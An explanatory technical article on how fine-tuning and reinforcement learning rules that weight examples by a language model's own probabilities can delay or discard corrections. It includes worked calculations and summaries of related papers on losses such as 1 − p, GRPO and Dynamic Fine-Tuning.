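# How weighting training data by a model's own probabilities can filter out corrections

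## How a training example changes a model, and where the model's own probabilities enter

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on examples, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that the text in the examples becomes more probable. Many training methods scale, clip or drop the effect of an example according to the probability the model already assigns it. Researchers have good reasons for such rules, since mislabelled examples tend to be improbable, and strong updates on improbable data can erase older skills or make training unstable. But a correction is also improbable, because there would be little to correct if the model already gave the right answer a high probability.

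Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.97 to "Sydney", 0.001 to "Canberra" and, for simplicity, the remaining 0.029 to "Melbourne". A training example then supplies "Canberra". The training rule determines whether that example changes the model and how strongly, and the strength can differ a thousandfold between common rules.

### The push on the logits

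Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; this example treats each city name as one token. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* shows that the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so Sydney's logit is about 6.9 higher than Canberra's. The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions; for a language model, the action is a token or sometimes a whole answer.

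The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, it is 6.9 for Canberra and 0.03 for Sydney. Entropy is the surprisal averaged over the model's own predictions. It measures how spread out those predictions are, so it is low when the model strongly favours a few options. Here it is about 0.14, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely cities.

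Training also needs a loss, a number that is high when the prediction was bad. The standard loss for fine-tuning is the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the target token. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each adjustable number, and training takes a small step against it. With respect to the logits, the gradient of −log p is simply prediction minus observation. Represent the target as a one-hot vector e, with a 1 at Canberra and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is then π − e, and the step pushes the logits in the opposite direction:

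e − π

In the example, the push is +0.999 on Canberra, −0.97 on Sydney and −0.029 on Melbourne. If the target had been Sydney, its logit would have received only +0.03. The total push is the sum over all tokens, ignoring signs, and *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on training from preferences, gives this total as 2(1 − p). It is 1.998 when the target is Canberra and 0.06 when it is Sydney, which is why a few low-probability tokens can dominate the sum over a whole answer. The standard loss pushes hardest where the model is most wrong, but the push on the target's logit never exceeds 1, even though the loss itself grows without bound as p approaches zero.

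Logits are outputs, so the push on them can act only by changing the parameters. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces one training step from the error in the logits to the new parameters, then to the new logits and, through the softmax, to the new probabilities. Tokens and contexts share parameters, so an example about something else can also move Canberra's logit, up or down. The softmax also multiplies each token's change by its current probability, so even the full push raises a probability of 0.001 slowly at first.

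### A weight on the push

A training method can multiply this push by a number w, giving w(e − π). Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* that many fine-tuning losses have the form −w log p, with the standard loss being the case w = 1. In other methods, w depends on the model's own probabilities, and the rules differ mainly in how. A gate is any rule of this kind, whether it scales the push smoothly or switches it on and off.

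A loss can act as a gate even if its formula contains no explicit weight. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers any loss f(p) that depends only on the target's probability p and never rises as p rises. The gradient of such a loss with respect to the logits is the standard one multiplied by w = −f′(p)·p. This gives w = 1 for the loss −log p and w = p for the loss 1 − p. The paper uses "prior" to mean what the model picked up in earlier training. It calls a loss prior-leaning if the model learns mostly from tokens it already considers fairly probable, and prior-averse if the model learns mostly from improbable ones. It also considers a hard threshold, which drops every target whose probability is outside a chosen range.

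| Weight w | Push on the target's logit at p = 0.001 | Push at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard loss) | 0.999 | 0.40 |
| p | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1 if p is at least 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Other gates use entropy, alone or together with p. They can respond to a confident conflict, where the model gives the target token a low probability and another token a high one, as in the Canberra example.

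*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for w between 0 and 1, a weighted step is identical to an unweighted step towards a blended target, made of w parts of the example and 1 − w parts of the model's current distribution. With w = p, the blend for the capital of Australia gives Canberra 0.002 and Sydney 0.969, so the example meant to teach "Canberra" trains the model towards a distribution almost identical to the one it already has.

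All this assumes that the training code computes w from the current model and then holds it constant during the step. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that differentiating the weight as well adds an extra term to the gradient. If w = p is not held constant, for example, the loss becomes −p log p. When p is below about 0.37, this loss shrinks as p falls, so the example would push the probability of Canberra further down. A constant weight that is never negative can weaken or strengthen the direct push towards the target, but it cannot reverse it.

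### Demonstrations, rewards and older data

In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes a demonstration, and training applies the loss to each of its tokens. The model is therefore trained on "Canberra" even if it would never have produced that word itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers and something else, such as a second model or an automatic checker, gives them a reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the update as the direction in which to move the parameters to make an action more likely, multiplied by a score for how good the action was. The score is usually the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The push on the logits has the same form as before, except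 that e now marks the token the model chose and the advantage replaces w.

The sign of the advantage matters more than one might expect. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" and receives an advantage of −1. Sydney's logit changes by −0.03, Melbourne's by +0.029 and Canberra's by +0.001. The penalty is small because a token's logit barely moves when the model was nearly certain to choose it and did. Almost all of what Sydney loses goes to Melbourne, which is also wrong.

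Training answers need not come from the current model. The behaviour policy, μ, is the model or agent that produced the training data. Training is on-policy if the current model has just produced the data, and off-policy if the data comes from an older or different source. Off-policy data is common even when a model trains only on its own answers. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an asynchronous system in which many workers generate answers of very different lengths, and the model has been updated several times by the time a long answer is finished.

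The usual remedy is the importance ratio, π/μ, which is the learner's probability for an action divided by the behaviour policy's. Suppose the data comes from a better-informed model that answers "Canberra" half the time, while the learner gives that answer a probability of 0.001. The ratio is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. "Canberra" appears in the data 500 times as often as in the learner's own answers, and weighting by the ratio undoes the excess, so that an average over the data estimates the reward the learner's own choices would earn. The weighting also removes 99.8 percent of the push towards the right answer. A ratio for a single token corrects only that choice; the preceding text still comes from μ, as Hu and colleagues stress.

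Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, fit fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one formula with four parts: a mask that can switch the signal off, a probability in the denominator, the advantage, and the gradient of π itself. Since the gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π, their formula amounts to a weight of

w = mask × (π / denominator) × advantage

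Standard fine-tuning puts π in the denominator, where it cancels the π in the numerator, and sets the advantage to 1. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the older policy's probability as the denominator. Some methods for outside data, where nobody recorded μ, use 1. The ratio is then π itself, so the Canberra example gets a weight of one thousandth, the same as under the loss 1 − p. The choice of denominator therefore affects whether an example counts for less when the model gives it a low probability.

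### Delayed, removed or never generated

A rule can fail to teach "Canberra" in different ways, with different remedies.

A small but positive w delays learning. Each repetition of the example still moves the model in the right direction, and with a weight such as w = p, the updates get larger as the probability rises. The model may eventually learn the example, but this can take many repetitions.

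A hard gate sets w to exactly zero below the threshold, so an example there has no direct effect, however often it is repeated. It can contribute only if training on other examples happens to raise Canberra's probability above the threshold through shared parameters. Even that is impossible if the training loop uses its data only once. Hu and colleagues discard each batch after a single update, and within a batch they drop a whole answer when the learner's probabilities for its tokens have moved too far, on average, since a worker generated it. At their default threshold, one token whose probability had fallen from 0.5 to 0.001 would be enough to drop a fifty-token answer, even if no other token's probability had changed.

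In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it samples itself, so it may never get a signal from a right answer it rarely produces. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that K independent samples are all wrong is (1 − p)^K, the formula *I-SDPO* (2026) uses. For p = 0.001, that chance is 98.4 percent with 16 samples and still 77 percent with 256. An even chance of at least one right answer takes about 693 samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage from the difference between its reward and the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to several related algorithms, and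 *Why2Speak* (2026) adds that learning would be most valuable on such prompts. According to *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the deciding factor is how much probability the initial policy puts on the right path.

If the model samples its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for anything else, the push averaged over all possible samples is p(e − π), the same as in fine-tuning with w = p. Fine-tuning applies a thousandth of the full push at every repetition, while sampling applies the full push about once in a thousand tries. If a run ends before the model samples "Canberra", the model has learned nothing about that answer, and reweighting the data would not help because there is no example to reweight.

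If a training signal was never generated, the remedy has to change where the answers come from. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes training methods as weighted supervised learning that differs in which contexts the model trains on, who supplies the labels, and how the labels are weighted. A missing signal is a problem with the contexts and labels. The problem is acute in self-training, where the model's own prediction serves as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for a true label. If the rule picks the most probable answer, "Sydney" becomes the target. On-policy data does have an advantage, though. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as changing behaviour in the contexts the current model actually reaches, and this helps to preserve the skills the model already has.

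### What an improbable target may be

In the strict sense, a correction is an accurate training signal for a case where the model currently favours a wrong answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.001. The label "Canberra" is then a correction. If the two probabilities were swapped and an annotator wrote "Sydney" by mistake, the label would still have a probability of 0.001, and the entropy would be the same. Any weight that depends only on these numbers must therefore treat the mistake and the correction alike.

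Many targets are improbable even though neither the model nor the demonstration is wrong, because language usually offers several ways to continue. Yu and colleagues give the example of "essentially" where "basically" would have worked as well. Entropy helps somewhat in identifying these cases, because a model that has learned several acceptable wordings tends to spread its probability among them.

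Researchers disagree about how to train on examples that conflict with a model's confident predictions. Li, He and colleagues suspect that when the model confidently prefers a coherent alternative, the demonstration may be noise, and training strongly on it could overwrite useful knowledge. Yu and colleagues want to keep strong emphasis on low-entropy positions, where the model is confident, because a mistake there is likely to be critical, such as a wrong number in a calculation. Each approach assumes that either the model or the data is usually right in these conflicts, but which is right more often depends on the model and the data.

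## Why such a weight delays corrections, and when a disagreement is one

A weight that gets smaller as the model gives the target a lower probability delays corrections. Whether it is worth using depends on how long the delay lasts and how often the labels that conflict with the model are right.

### How long a correction takes

Suppose a question has two possible answers, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and every training step uses the correct label, "Canberra". Let z be Canberra's logit minus Sydney's, so that Canberra's probability is the sigmoid of z, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The illustrative calculation below assumes that training moves z directly, that no other example affects z, and that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion (gradient flow).

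The speed of z is minus the slope of the loss. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p), the standard loss −log p gives

dz/dt = 1 − p

while the loss 1 − p gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p, which appears in both, slows training once the model is nearly certain of the right answer. The extra factor p also slows it while the model is still wrong.

The time a correction takes is the sum of each small change in z divided by the speed, up to z = 0, where the two answers are equally likely. If Canberra starts with probability p0, the starting odds against it are r = (1 − p0)/p0. The correction takes exactly ln r + 1 − 1/r under −log p, and r + 2 ln r − 1/r under 1 − p. For small p0, these times are about ln(1/p0) + 1 and 1/p0.

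Let one unit of time be how long the full push of 1 would take to raise z by 1. Starting from p0 = 0.1, the correction takes 3.1 units under the standard loss, −log p, and 13.3 under 1 − p. Starting from 0.001, it takes 7.9 and 1,013. Making the right answer a hundred times rarer adds about five units under −log p and about a thousand under 1 − p.

Most of that wait comes at the start. Under the loss 1 − p, raising Canberra's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 501 of the 1,013 units, compared with 0.7 units under −log p. If a developer stopped the run halfway, the model would still answer "Sydney" almost every time, and a test of its answers alone would show no progress.

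The two losses, −log p and 1 − p, belong to a family that Li and colleagues study, (1 − p^α)/α. The first is the limit as α goes to zero, and the second is the case α = 1. A larger α makes the loss more prior-leaning. The speed is p^α(1 − p), and the time for p to rise from p0 to one half grows like p0^(−α)/α as long as p0^α is small.

| α | Loss | Time from p0 = 0.1 | Time from p0 = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
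| 0 (limit) | −log p | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 2(1 − √p) | 6.2 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 − p | 13.3 | 1,013 |
| 2 | (1 − p²)/2 | 71 | 502,000 |

Li and colleagues also train with α = 10. At p0 = 0.001, the formula then gives about 10^29 units, so the loss behaves as if it had a threshold, though none is written into it.

A larger learning rate can't make up for a small weight without also enlarging the steps on every other example. Multiplying every step by a thousand would cancel a weight of one thousandth. But a target at p = 0.5 already has a weight of 0.5 under the loss 1 − p, and steps a thousand times larger would change the model far too much on all such targets.

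### Reinforcement learning has the same delay without a gate

The model can also learn without labels, from a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". The expected reward is p, and maximising p is the same as minimising 1 − p, so the push averaged over the model's own answers is the same as in fine-tuning with w = p. Exact on-policy policy gradient uses this average push, so it moves z at speed p(1 − p) even though the algorithm has no explicit gate.

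*Delightful Distributed Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) gives the same result for a choice among any number of actions, one of which is correct. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as advantages do, makes no difference on average, because it adds a multiple of the average of e − π over the model's own choices, which is zero. Penalties for wrong answers therefore do not speed up the exact update, though they can make individual samples less noisy.

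Other ways of computing the advantage do change the speed. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that the choice of advantage determines which function of p the training maximises. Plain policy gradient maximises p itself. GRPO, which in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, maximises a function close to the arcsine of √p. In the two-answer example, that division changes the speed to √(p(1 − p)), and the time from p0 = 0.001 falls from 1,013 units to about 63, which is still eight times as long as under the standard loss.

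Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on whichever of its own answers pass a check, comes close to maximising log p, but only while p is well above one over the number of samples. With 16 samples per prompt and p = 0.001, most prompts yield no right answer to fine-tune on, so learning is again delayed, this time because finding a right answer takes many samples.

*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) finds that several of these algorithms, including GRPO, move the correct answer in the same direction and differ only in how strongly. The weight is p for Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, gives the weight kp(1 − p)^(k−1). This helps when the correct answer is rare, because the weight is then about k times Dr.GRPO's, but the weight still shrinks in proportion to p.

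### Escaping from a wrong answer

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses this slowness for exact policy gradient when every action has its own logit. An action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The paper proves that training always reaches the best action eventually, and that the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 0.001 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees nothing for the first million steps.

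An upper limit on the shortfall doesn't show whether training is really that slow. In the same year, Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved a lower limit on the time in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. From some starting points, policy gradient with a step size of at most 1 takes at least time C/(Δ·p0) to escape a suboptimal action, where p0 is the best action's starting probability, Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up, and C is a constant. In their simulations, the escape time also grew in proportion to 1/p0. Larger learning rates and rescaled gradients did not work well even in these toy problems.

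They blame the factor π(a) in the gradient, which "potentially discounts the signal from high-reward actions". They replace the softmax with probabilities proportional to the absolute value of each score raised to a power k. The factor then becomes π(a)^(1−1/k), which equals 1 when k = 1 and so has no effect. But the guarantee for this method gets worse as the number of actions grows, and language models have a great many tokens to choose from.

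The result also applies outside on-policy training. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) considers any objective that is linear in π, including one estimated from logged data. It gives a problem in which gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best achievable value for a number of steps proportional to K, the number of available actions. This fits the two-answer calculation, since a model that starts with equal probabilities over the actions has p0 = 1/K.

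With one right answer and rewards of 0 and 1, exact policy gradient can be slow to raise the right answer's probability but never lowers it, because that probability is the expected reward. With partial credit, the probability can fall. Mei, Xiao and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and started the policy with 94 percent probability on the worst. When the best action started at 5 percent and the runner-up at 1 percent, training came close to the optimum within 100 steps. It took more than 7,000 steps when the best action started at 1 percent and the runner-up at 5 percent.

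The arithmetic of the first step explains the difference. From the bad start, the average reward is 0.149. The runner-up's logit therefore rises at 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.149), or about 0.038, while the best action's rises at only 0.01 × (1 − 0.149), or about 0.009. The runner-up comes to dominate, and the best action's probability falls even though its logit is rising. The policy then has to move slowly away from a new wrong answer that is nearly as good as the right one. The same thing might happen to a coding model that earns most of the reward for a familiar program that passes nine tests out of ten.

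Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why a policy can stay stuck when it puts nearly all its probability on a suboptimal action. When the policy occasionally tries worse actions, its average reward falls below the suboptimal action's reward, which gives that action a positive advantage. Because that action's probability is close to 1, its logit grows at almost the full rate, while the growth of the best action's logit is multiplied by a tiny probability. Occasionally trying better actions has the opposite effect and helps the policy escape. Mei and Osband also cite a proof that escape takes exponential time in the worst case, even with exact gradients.

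### Vanishing gradients in language models

These theorems mostly concern policies that are nearly certain of one action. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, point out that language models are rarely so certain of a whole answer. They prove more generally that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. The gradient therefore almost vanishes when nearly all of those answers earn the same low reward, even if the model spreads its probability over thousands of them. PPO has the same problem at the start of each iteration.

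They also compared training times for a simplified linear classifier. Under policy gradient, the time until the right label becomes the most probable grows at least as fast as one over the squared standard deviation of the reward. Under supervised fine-tuning, it grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. With two labels, their exact formulas reduce to the two in the calculation above, apart from constant factors that come from using rewards of 1 and −1 and letting both logits move.

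A reinforcement learning run could also be slow simply because the model never happened to sample a good answer. Razin and colleagues ruled this out using small classifiers with few enough labels to compute the average gradient exactly, without sampling. They first trained the classifiers on images or sentence pairs with several random labels per example, then gave each example a single correct label. For a tenth of the examples, the classifier had not seen the correct label with that example before, so the label started with very little probability. Even with the exact gradient, policy gradient failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning did so quickly.

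On real text, the effect is harder to separate from the effects of sampling, but the evidence supports the same conclusion. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, there were many prompts on which the model's answers all earned roughly the same low reward. On one of the three, a set of questions about stories called NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default did worse than the default, as did higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus.

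The supervised phase could be short. With 40 percent of the usual steps and labels for 1 percent of the prompts, the later reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after the full phase. This makes sense if the standard loss, whose gradient does not shrink as p does, carries the model past the slow stretch where policy gradient would spend most of its time. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, are tiny by current standards. A larger model will start with fewer prompts on which every answer is equally bad, but the theorem still applies to those prompts.

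### When the label is more likely to be right than the model

A long delay is harmful only if the delayed labels are right. Suppose again that a question has two possible answers. The model's favourite answer is wrong at a rate ε and the label is wrong at a rate η, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreement is a correction if the model is the one at fault, so the share of disagreements that are corrections is

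ε(1 − η) / [ε(1 − η) + η(1 − ε)]

This exceeds one half exactly when ε exceeds η. A rule that drops every disagreement therefore removes more corrections than mistakes if the model is less reliable than the labels, and the reverse if it is more reliable.

Comparing the model's error rate ε with the labels' error rate η still works when their errors are not independent. Annotators and models may share misconceptions, such as the common belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If both are wrong together at a rate s, corrections occur at the rate ε − s and label mistakes at the rate η − s, so corrections are still the majority of disagreements exactly when ε exceeds η. Shared errors make agreement less reassuring, though, because some of it is agreement on the wrong answer.

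But ε is rarely the same on every topic. In an invented set of 10,000 examples, 10 percent of the labels on each topic are wrong. The model gets 2 percent of questions wrong in the topics that make up 95 percent of the data, and 60 percent wrong in the rest.

| Topics | Examples | Disagreements | Corrections | Label mistakes | Share that are corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9,500 | 1,102 | 171 | 931 | 16% |
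| Weak | 500 | 290 | 270 | 20 | 93% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,392 | 441 | 951 | 32% |

Overall, the model errs 4.9 percent of the time and the labels 10 percent, and only 32 percent of disagreements are corrections. A developer who looked at these averages would conclude that the model is the better judge and drop the disagreements. On the strong topics, this cuts the proportion of wrong labels from 10 percent to 0.2 percent. On the weak topics, it removes all 270 corrections and leaves 30 wrong labels among the remaining 210 examples, which raises the proportion from 10 percent to 14 percent. The weak topics make up only 5 percent of the data but contain 61 percent of the corrections.

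With more than two possible answers, the model and the label can disagree when both are wrong, and such a disagreement is not a correction either. Even if they disagreed every time both were wrong, 84 percent of the disagreements on the weak topics would still be corrections. Losing a correction and learning a mistake may also do different amounts of harm. If losing a correction does three times as much, it is better to keep a disagreement whenever the chance that it is a correction exceeds one quarter, and even the overall rate of 32 percent is above that threshold.

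A defender of probability-based gates can reply that they do not treat all disagreements alike. They use the model's probability for each target, and that probability ought to be higher where the model is unsure of itself. The reply is sound if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gives a probability of 0.97 are right 97 percent of the time. In the two-answer case, p is then the chance that the target is right before anyone has looked at the label. Once a label with error rate η supports it, the chance becomes

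p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η]

For "Canberra" at p = 0.001, with labels that err 10 percent of the time, the chance that the label is right is 0.9 percent, so ignoring it would be sensible. Labels would have to err less than once in a thousand for that chance to exceed 50 percent. The weight w = p equals the chance that the label is right only when η is one half, which makes labels no better than coin flips. When labels are more reliable than that, the weight is lower than the chance. At p = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the chance is 50 percent, five times the weight.

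But a model that gives the true capital a probability of 0.001 is badly calibrated on that question, and a gate does the most harm on such questions. Good average calibration does not help much, because the topics the model knows well also dominate this average.

Li and colleagues come closest to a theory of when each kind of loss is better. They measure a model's strength in a domain by the mean probability it gives to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The mean is about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles whose letters are drawn with other characters. In a simplified setting, they prove that the loss 1 − p reduces errors faster than −log p at the start of training if the model is strong, and more slowly if it is weak. Their fine-tuning experiments show the same reversal.

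Their weak model, however, spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the theorem does not cover a model that is confidently wrong, such as one that gives "Sydney" 97 percent. Li and colleagues warn that predicted probability can differ from real ability when a model hallucinates with confidence. A low mean probability is also ambiguous, because either poor labels or a poor model can cause it. To tell the two apart, someone has to check a sample of disagreements against a reliable source, topic by topic. With shares as far apart as 16 and 93 percent, a few dozen disagreements per topic would be enough.

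## Fine-tuning losses weighted by the probability of the target

The slow loss in the calculation above, 1 − p, is also popular for fine-tuning language models. It beats the standard loss by a wide margin on mathematics, but can fail completely on tasks where the model has little prior knowledge.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, wanted to explain why fine-tuned models often generalise less well than models trained by reinforcement learning. They rewrote the fine-tuning gradient as if the model had produced the answers itself. Imagine drawing an answer y from the model and giving it a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration y* and 0 otherwise. The model may rarely produce y*, so the formula divides by π(y) to make up for that:

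gradient of log π(y*) = average, over y drawn from π, of reward(y) × (1/π(y)) × gradient of log π(y)

Standard fine-tuning can be seen as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the model's probability of the target. If the target is "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the reward is 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that this reward makes training unstable and causes the model to overfit to rare tokens.

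Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels the 1/p factor with a one-line code change. It multiplies each token's loss by p, the model's current probability for that token, treating that multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The loss 1 − p already has this weighting built in, so the method has exactly the same gradient as that loss, or as −p, which differs from it only by a constant.

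The algebra is right, but a hidden reward of 1,000 does not mean that the standard gradient is too large. The model would sample "Canberra" only once in a thousand tries, so the two factors cancel, and the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.999. The large reward would cause trouble only if someone estimated the gradient by sampling. The fix removes the compensation for rarity, so fine-tuning has the same average gradient as on-policy reinforcement learning and is just as slow when the right answer is rare. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

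Wu and colleagues trained five open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection. They tested the models on five sets of problems, averaging over 16 sampled solutions to each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, solved 21.25 percent before fine-tuning, 23.62 percent after standard fine-tuning and 37.15 percent after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The other four models also improved more with Dynamic Fine-Tuning than with standard fine-tuning. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American contest, standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.68 to 2.48 percent, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 8.56 percent.

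A badly tuned baseline does not seem to explain the gap. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat standard fine-tuning at all four learning rates Wu and colleagues tried, and it passed standard fine-tuning's best result within the first 20 steps. Weighting each token separately mattered. When they weighted whole solutions by their probability instead, the small model's score stayed at about 16 percent, where it had started, because the probability of a long text is so small that the weighting removed nearly all of the training signal.

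### Where the loss leads

Xie and colleagues proved that a weighted step is equivalent to a step towards a blended target. When the weight w equals p, the model's probability for the demonstrated token, the blended target gives that token a probability of 2p − p² and multiplies the probability of every other token by 1 − p. A demonstrated token at 0.5 has a target of 0.75, a substantial correction, but as p approaches zero, the target approaches the distribution the model already has. Xie and colleagues object that this weighting doesn't help when the model gives a token a low probability because it lacks the knowledge that fine-tuning was supposed to supply.

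Their remedy keeps the weight p on the label but fills the rest of the target with a mixture of the model's own distribution and a teacher's. The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This gave the best average in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tried. However, a teacher can supply the missing push towards "Canberra" only if it has learned the capital, and a teacher derived from the same model may make the same mistakes.

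The losses −p and −log p also have different minima, so they favour different models however long training runs. Suppose that 60 percent of the demonstrations in some context continue with token A and 40 percent with token B. The average of −log p is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, while the average of −p is lowest when A has a probability of 1. Putting all the probability on A is ideal if the Bs are labelling mistakes. If both tokens are acceptable wordings, the model needlessly loses variety, and if the Bs are corrections by a more careful minority of annotators, the model ends up giving the corrections no probability.

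Researchers in image classification had found both the benefit and the drawback of these losses years earlier. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed the family (1 − p^q)/q, which Li and colleagues later applied to language models with α in place of q. At q = 1 the loss equals mean absolute error up to a constant factor, and earlier work had proved that mean absolute error tolerates labels that are wrong at random, as long as the right label stays the most common. But classifiers trained with it learned very slowly. On clean labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the best accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.29 percent, while a classifier trained with −log p reached 39.92 percent after seven. An untrained classifier gives each class a probability of about 1 percent, so at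 first this loss gives every label little weight. Zhang and Sabuncu settled on values of q between 0 and 1. They also tried dropping every example whose label had a probability below a threshold, but warned against doing so at the start of training, when the predictions are still poor.

A pretrained language model starts out giving most tokens of a typical demonstration a high probability, so whether the old trade-off still applies depends on the task.

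### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

*Beyond Log Likelihood* is the most thorough test of this. For a loss with exponent α, the size of the gradient on the target's logit is p^α(1 − p), which is largest at p = α/(1 + α). The peak is therefore near p = 0 for the standard loss, at 0.5 for the loss −p, and at 0.91 for the loss with α = 10. Li and colleagues expected the best loss to depend on the model's existing ability at a task. They arrange tasks along a "model-capability continuum", measured by the mean probability of the training tokens before fine-tuning.

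Mathematics is at the strong end, with 67,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT. Medical reasoning is in the middle, with 23,000 examples. Figfont puzzles, in which the model has to read a word made of drawn letters, are at the weak end, with 40,000 generated for training and 20,000 for testing. Every model trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data.

| Task and model | Mean probability before training | Untrained | −log p | −log p, dropping p < 0.2 | −p |
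|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.55 | 33.56 | not tested | 33.83 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.89 | 47.23 | not tested | 45.89 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 35.20 | not tested | 0.00 |

The last four columns give the average percentage correct, which for the puzzles means an exact match.

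On mathematics, the smooth weight and the hard threshold both beat the standard loss with all four models. The threshold doesn't change the loss on tokens with probability above 0.2, so the damage that standard fine-tuning does here must come from the tokens below 0.2. On medicine, the results are close. The standard loss is ahead by one or two points with both LLaMA models, and the losses differ by less than half a point with both Qwen models.

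The puzzle result is the most striking, but it depends heavily on one model. The other three models barely learned the task under either loss, solving between 0.60 and 1.34 percent of the puzzles with −log p and none with −p.

Instruction data in seven languages with little text online, including Nepali, Yoruba and Zulu, provides a more natural example of weak knowledge. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 7.1 percent on a multiple-choice test before fine-tuning, 11.5 percent after fine-tuning with −p, and 16.1 percent with −log p. The model still improved with −p here, but by less, as one would expect if learning with −p is slow and a single epoch ends it too early. In programming, as in mathematics, −p worked better. A Qwen model specialised in code averaged 77.8 percent with −p and 74.7 percent with −log p.

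### Why mathematics rewards ignoring improbable tokens

To find out which tokens hurt performance, Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by the probability that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave them before training, then trained on selected subsets. Training on only low-probability tokens gave poor results under every loss. Leaving out the bottom 10 percent removed most of the standard loss's disadvantage. Training on only the top 10 percent gave the best results.

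That last result is odd if fine-tuning is supposed to teach mathematics. Over 80 percent of the tokens started with probabilities above 0.55, so those in the top tenth must have been very close to 1, and the model could learn almost nothing from any one of them. A sweep over α also implies that the gains from this training depend very little on tokens to which the model gave low probability. Accuracy rose until α was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10, where a token at p = 0.5 has a weight of about one thousandth.

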